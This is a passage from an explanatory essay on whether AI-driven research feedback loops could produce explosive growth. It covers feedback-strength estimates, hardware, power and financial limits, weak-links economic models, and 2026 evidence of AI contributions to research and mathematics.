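If compute is fixed, only the last term changes. When λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. When λ is smaller than β, improvements get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and growth fades. The ratio of the two exponents is the feedback strength:

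r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. With fixed compute, growth speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The table shows how much difference this makes if λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

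| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | About 510 years |
| 0.825 | 1.16 times as long | 10.6 years |
| 1 | The same time | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Kremer's model of population, but software would reach a physical limit before then.

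Most inventions that help their own designers have a very low r. A photocopier, for example, lets the engineers who design photocopiers copy their drawings faster. If copying takes up 5% of their time, even a machine that copied instantly would make them only about 5% more productive. The next photocopier would arrive slightly sooner, but it could not save them any more copying time.

AI could do much more of its designers' work than a photocopier can, but it could still run into the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a first generation of AI researchers that finds ways to double the performance of the next. That generation then manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains keep shrinking, so progress jumps and then slows down.

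### Growing compute with weak feedback

Compute is not fixed, and its growth makes weak feedback more important than the table suggests. Let compute grow at a constant rate c. AI research effort then grows at

growth rate of S = c + growth rate of A

As in the earlier formula for steady growth, the growth rate of A stays constant only when it equals r times the growth rate of S. Substituting this into the equation gives

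growth rate of S = c / (1 − r)

This holds only when r is below 1. If r is 0.5, effort grows twice as fast as compute. With compute doubling every nine months, AI research effort doubles every four and a half months, which means it grows about 6.3-fold a year. Half of that growth comes from new chips and the other half from software that makes better use of them.

If hardware capacity instead kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as agent capacity did in the year to mid-2026, the same formula would give 21-fold growth in effort, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold. But Epoch AI expects hardware growth to slow.

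The growth rate is very sensitive to r as r approaches 1. At r = 0.825, effort would double every 1.6 months. At r = 1 or above, growth has no steady rate and keeps speeding up for as long as the equation holds. Whether r is 0.8 or 1.2 is therefore critical if compute stops growing, but both values imply extremely fast growth while compute continues to double every nine months.

### How strong the feedback is

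*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated frequently. Newer versions can play as well as older ones with less computing time, and the saving measures the gain in software efficiency. The estimate of r for chess is about 0.83, slightly too low for a self-sustaining loop.

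Other estimates are higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, summarises the results across computer vision, computer chess and other software as an r of about 1.25. It allows a roughly tenfold range in the parameter that corresponds to β. If that range is centred on the default value, r could be between about 0.4 and 4.

In a 2025 study for Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a similar range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. In their model, r also falls as software approaches its limits, so even a feedback loop that starts with r above 1 eventually fades. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse give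 roughly even odds that software feedback would speed up AI progress.

These estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above 1. The simplest method divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, but the result depends on whose effort is counted. Suppose software efficiency doubled ten times while the number of people working on the best programs doubled eight times. Then r is 1.25. If the relevant group is everyone who works on similar programs, and their number doubled only five times, r is 2. As Erdil and colleagues point out, the difference is largest in new fields, where a narrow group can grow very quickly from a small base.

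Past improvements also depended on more compute for experiments. In the same example, suppose this compute doubled 16 times and mattered as much as the number of people. Total research input would then have doubled 12 times, and r would fall from 1.25 to 0.83. Most estimates based only on the number of people therefore probably overstate how well software could improve itself on a fixed number of chips.

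Progress in a field can also come from research outside it. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Counting only the work on chess programs leaves out most of the research that made this possible.

The most serious weakness is that the data often fail to show any effect of research effort. Erdil and colleagues report that a formula that includes effort frequently fits the record no better than one in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They do not conclude that research is useless. Effort and efficiency both rose fairly steadily, so the data reveal little about what would have happened if effort had grown at a different rate. Chess programs are also a doubtful guide to AI systems that do research, since a better chess program cannot write the next one.

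### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also increase its own numbers through hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

- **Software:** AI systems find better algorithms, so the same chips do more work.
- **Chip design:** AI systems design better chips, so a factory's output provides more compute.
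- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots build more chip factories, power stations and data centres.

The loops differ in how long they take. Developers can use a better algorithm as soon as they have tested it or trained a new model with it. A better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed, which usually takes years. New factories also take years, and they need machines from suppliers that may have to expand too.

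Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses a nuclear reactor to show why both strength and delay matter. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction sustains itself if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is at least one. In the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

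In AI, software feedback is like the prompt neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and hardware feedback is like the delayed ones. Software feedback might be too weak to sustain growth by itself, but strong enough when combined with the other feedback loops. AI research effort would then accelerate, but only as fast as companies could build and install new hardware.

The growth formula can include chip design. Suppose that each doubling of effort leads to r₁ doublings of software efficiency and r₂ doublings of performance per chip, while the number of chips grows at a rate of n. Then

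growth rate of S = n / (1 − r₁ − r₂)

Growth now speeds up without limit if r₁ and r₂ add up to 1 or more, even if neither reaches 1 alone. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors per chip doubled more than 21 times. That would make r₂ about 5 for past progress in chips, far above the threshold of 1.

This number is a poor forecast because engineers achieved much of the increase by shrinking transistors, and some transistor parts are now only a few dozen atoms across. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't always double the useful work they do, and chip research needs expensive laboratories as well as designers. But r₂ can be much lower than 5. If software has an r₁ of 0.5, chip design needs to contribute only another 0.5.

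The production loop partly exists already. Companies sell the work of their AI systems and spend the proceeds on more chips, though people still build the chip factories. Li and Bye report that the revenue of the leading AI developers has recently grown about fivefold a year. The loop requires only that AI do work customers will pay for, which need not be research.

### Limits on power, chips, money and software

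MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them, probably within a decade. They assume that compute for running AI can grow by the same factor. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings, which take ten years at nine months each.

If chips did not become more efficient, the supply of electricity would stop growth earlier. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world now generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If AI draws 30 gigawatts, its use could double just under seven times before it reached that total, which would take about five years at the current pace of compute growth. AI will not get all the world's electricity, so most of the 13.3 doublings would have to come from new power stations and more efficient chips.

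Data centres are expensive as well. A site that Anthropic and Amazon use in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost around $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that price, data centres using all the world's present electricity would cost about $110 trillion, close to a year of world economic output.

Investors are already paying for growth that companies' current income can't support for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would take it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US output. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the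 cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, companies have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

Continued investment depends on demand. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the expected compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At the recent rate of growth, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They warn that the result could be a glut of AI agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* points to the opposite danger, that demand for agents will soon exceed the capacity to run them. The price of the best models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. A shortage would make it more expensive to use agents for research but would encourage companies to build more data centres, while a glut would make research cheap for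 a while and then discourage new investment.

AI agents run on chips, so the supply of chips limits growth even when money is available. Memory makers have to expand before anyone can build more AI chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so as the total stock grows, manufacturers have to produce more each year just to replace the old ones.

Software has the most distant and least certain limit. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, training a language model takes, by some measures, very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood. To match the brain, software efficiency would have to double about 17 more times. They think the true limit is far beyond the brain, but nobody knows how much of that efficiency ordinary chips can reach.

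If compute stopped growing first, software improvements could continue the expansion by themselves only if r were at least 1. If r were 0.5 and λ were 1, and compute had been doubling every nine months until it stopped, the next doubling of AI research effort would take 13 months instead of four and a half. Each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so the fifth would take more than 17 years.

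## Whether more AI researchers would bring sustained progress

AI research effort could double many more times before chips, electricity or money run short. Technology might still advance much more slowly than research effort grows, because problems get harder and research also needs experiments, equipment and people to apply its results.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in detail against the view that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. Sustained technological progress requires far less than such an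 explosion, so Thorstad could be right about Bostrom's model even if AI brings decades of rapid growth.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers could cope better with the burden of knowledge, since one system can hold more than any person can learn. But Thorstad argues that growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would still run out of easy discoveries.

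In the idea production function, this means β stays above zero whoever does the research. That limits what a fixed amount of research can achieve, but growth also depends on how fast research effort rises. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not severely hinder modest advances beyond present knowledge, but he thinks it does when improvement has to continue over many orders of magnitude.

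The production function shows how long growth in research effort could more than offset the rising difficulty of research. The table uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and initial growth of 1.25% a year, as in the first worked example. It assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year, the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, until it reaches a ceiling.

| Total rise in effort | Time to reach the ceiling | Technology by then | Next doubling of technology | The doubling after that |
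|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 1.3 times today's | 8 years | 42 years |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 3.9 times | 3.7 years | 19 years |
| 10 million-fold | 10 years | 33 times | 3.5 years | 19 years |

Once research effort stops growing, each doubling of technology takes more than five times as long as the last, so Thorstad is right about the long run. But in the middle row, technology first advances as much in six years as it would in over a century at 1.25% a year. This assumes that only research effort limits progress.

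The result is also very sensitive to λ. In estimates from past data, a lower λ comes with a lower β, so the forecast hardly changes, but the two might not fall together for AI. Copies of one model could duplicate each other's work far more than people do, without the problems being any easier. If λ were 0.3 for AI researchers and β stayed at 2.4, a 10,000-fold rise in effort would improve technology by only about 30% before effort stopped growing.

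Some evidence suggests that AI is already crowding researchers into fewer topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 that found natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, so the threefold difference doesn't measure what AI added. Another study it cites found the opposite effect on topics. After DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

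Competition could also push companies towards smaller advances. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it helps rivals too, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may turn to safer, incremental work.

### Which of Thorstad's evidence is out of date

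Thorstad uses world population to warn against assuming that fast growth will continue. The comparison shows that growth that has accelerated in the past may not keep accelerating. But it is a poor guide to when growth in AI will stop, because rising incomes reduced births but have so far increased spending on chips.

His evidence that hardware growth is slowing is outdated. He cites forecasters who expected Moore's Law to end in the 2020s or thought it had already ended. Transistors are getting harder to shrink, but the supply of AI computing power has kept growing fast because manufacturers have made more chips and designed them better for AI.

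Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. One of his examples is the Elo rating, which measures the strength of chess and Go players. However, Elo is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds.

He then challenges his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now has a candidate in the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they take people. That length has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It previously doubled every seven months. Task length is not the same as intelligence,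 and developers' spending rose exponentially too, so this does not show that each dollar buys as much progress as before.

Thorstad's objection to generalising from one period still holds. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that better designers produce proportionately better AI systems, and used the computing pioneer Alan Turing as his example. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about later growth. The same problem affects estimates of the feedback strength r, because they also come from past improvements in software.

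### Why unlimited software would add only 2%

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks does not depend on old data. If nine-tenths of a program's running time disappears and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times as fast. Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back a whole process in this way.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that desktop computer users have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a complicated calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

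Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. The economy's output comes from many tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

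Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is one-half, the exponent is 1 and unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer. People would no longer have to pay for software, but they would need as many houses, meals and nurses as before.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
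| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, and the last row shows how much the results depend on that choice. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital as a whole can replace labour, but that is a slightly different quantity. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines do most of the thinking.

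The 2% calculation covers only the tasks that software performs now, so it is also not a forecast of what AI will do. It leaves out the jobs that AI could take over from people and the discoveries AI could make about everything else.

### Growth when machines also do the research

The full model includes both effects. New ideas improve machines quickly but improve people by only 0.5% a year. As machines improve and wages rise, companies automate more tasks. Laboratories use the same goods as the rest of the economy, so the machines that take over work in factories also take over work in research. More automation raises output, which pays for more research, which produces ideas that allow more automation. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and β = 3, so ideas still get harder to find.

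They simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has since 1950, and machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Economic growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, all machines improve as fast as computers have, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people, and economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13%. In the March version of this second future, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

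In both versions of the future, people and machines share the work for a long time. Between the two extremes of complete automation and a fixed set of human tasks, Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Long-run growth then follows a formula much like the one for AI software:

growth of income per person = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation. In the slower simulation Φ is 0.95, so population growth of 1% a year would produce income growth of 19% a year after a very long transition. But if population stops growing, as the United Nations expects in the 2080s, long-run income growth would also be zero. In this simulation, AI would greatly multiply the effect of population growth but not replace it. In the faster simulation Φ is about 2, and growth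 accelerates even with a constant population.

Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on Jones and Tonetti's measurements, which they call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By this method, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the simulations would need quite different numbers.

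### Weak links inside the laboratory

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to a single research field. (He is the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, not the Jones who co-authored the weak-links model.) He finds that how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

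Suppose AI does half of a project's tasks instantly and for nothing, and the tasks combine as a harmonic average, which gives most weight to the weakest. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so research goes twice as fast. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the other half of the tasks, which doubles its speed again. In general,

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of spending on the remaining tasks)²

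About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, buildings and materials. The table shows what the formula implies. The first four rows are Benjamin Jones's examples, and the last combines two of his assumptions.

| What AI does perfectly | Spending on the remaining tasks | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour inputs | 83% | 1.4 times |
| All non-labour inputs | 67% | 2.25 times |
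| All non-labour inputs and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| All non-labour inputs and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 times |
| Half of the non-labour inputs and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 times |

AI cannot replace a telescope or a particle accelerator, so in most sciences the last row is more realistic than the one above it. The gains could be enormous in pure mathematics and software, where the work is almost entirely thinking, but modest in drug development.

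These are also short-run gains. With β = 2.4, a permanent tenfold increase in research speed would eventually leave technology only about 2.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) says that statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet he sees no sign that economics now advances ten times as fast. He also cites AlphaFold, which won its makers a Nobel Prize. A protein's shape is only one of many things a drug designer needs to know, and most of the others require experiments.

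His evidence for the harmonic average is indirect, because it comes from work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how the abilities of co-authors and co-inventors combine in a team. A weak team member may hold back a project more than a slow task does, because researchers can often find a way around a task. For instance, a chemist who can predict which compounds will fail has fewer to test.

### Whether AI research needs more computing power

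The dispute over weak links matters most for research on AI itself, because the feedback loop would start there. AI experiments consist of training and testing models, which takes a lot of computing power. If computing made up half of a company's research costs and the harmonic formula applied, unlimited thinking could speed up its research by at most four times.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two could easily replace each other, so more AI researchers would compensate for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each became nearly useless without the other. Ten years of data on four companies is too little to determine which model is right.

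Tom Davidson, of Forethought, has argued that researchers with limited computing power could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop unpromising ones sooner. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so a company cannot do all its testing on small models. AI researchers also run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less computing power left to test their ideas.

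However, computing power is a weak link that improves quickly. If thinking were unlimited and experiments were the only constraint, AI research could still speed up about 2.5-fold a year if computing power kept growing at its recent rate. This figure doesn't account for research becoming more difficult. Anthropic may have this in mind in its scenario of full self-improvement, in which, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress.

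### What AI contributed to research in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. It gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to AI models and 24 human experts. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

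If that advantage carried over to all of a company's experiments, it would be worth as much as 11 months of growth in computing power. This supports Davidson's argument that better judgement can partly replace chips. But eight problems are a small sample, and recruited experts may do worse on an unfamiliar problem than researchers do on problems they have studied for years.

An internal test at Anthropic provides similar evidence. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

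In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate the importance of each contribution, and an outside expert might rate them differently.

Research at Anthropic has sped up much less than one might expect from these numbers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a large majority of its new code and that AI had made its research significantly faster. But it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Weak links would explain this. If AI did 26% of the human tasks perfectly and helped with nothing else, the speed-up would be at most 1.5 times under Benjamin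 Jones's formula. The match is only rough, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, and AI companies spend far more on computing than the average laboratory.

Mathematics has very few physical bottlenecks, and AI has achieved some of its most impressive results there. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves concentrate. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had proved in three dimensions only the year before. In November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding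 Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Specialists had worked on these problems for years, so they were among the hard problems that Thorstad compares to the deep fish in a pond. The proofs show that AI can solve problems that people had tried and failed to solve, which a simple count of additional researchers would miss. Problems may still be getting harder, however. Companies announce their successes, and nobody can calculate research productivity from a list of proofs without knowing how often the same systems fail.

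### Forecasts of AI that replaces researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, their highest estimate of the chance that it would arrive before 2029 was 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

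For comparison, the median AI researcher in a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years. Forecasts have moved quickly because AI has improved quickly, but the new ones depend heavily on a single estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. They moved by years after one update, and could move back after another.

If the forecast is right, thinking and choosing will no longer be weak links in AI research, but weak links will remain in medicine, construction and farming. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the weight economists give such bottlenecks. An early version of Jones and Tonetti's simulations implied that output would be only 4% higher by 2040, while many AI researchers and executives expect large effects within years.

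In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In a 2026 model by Davidson and others, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, growth can also become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is consistent with that in principle, so the dispute is mainly about how soon machines can take over the remaining tasks.

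### From faster research to a faster economy

A breakthrough in one field can add little to total output. Suppose software makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 50% more productive every year. In the first year, it adds one percentage point to growth. But as software gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so it adds less each year. If σ is one-half, all the later years together can add only about one more percentage point. Jones shows that computing's share of the American economy has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% for four decades, although computers are now everywhere.

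AI can raise growth for long only if it improves the tasks on which people spend most of their money. It could do the work itself or find ideas that make the work easier. Either can take a long time after the technology first works. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can be slow to adapt.

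Robots could speed this up by building more robots, laboratories and power stations. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation implicitly assumes something similar, because in it every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have. Physical machines have rarely improved that fast, and the evidence from 2026 about coding, choosing experiments and proving theorems is little help in predicting whether they will.

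At the 30% growth a year that Bayesian Investor expects by 2040, the economy would double in less than three years. At 13%, doubling would take almost six years, and at the 2.5% that Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation reaches by 2075, it would take about 28. AI can do research in all three forecasts, and the largest differences come from how soon it also does the work that surrounds research.
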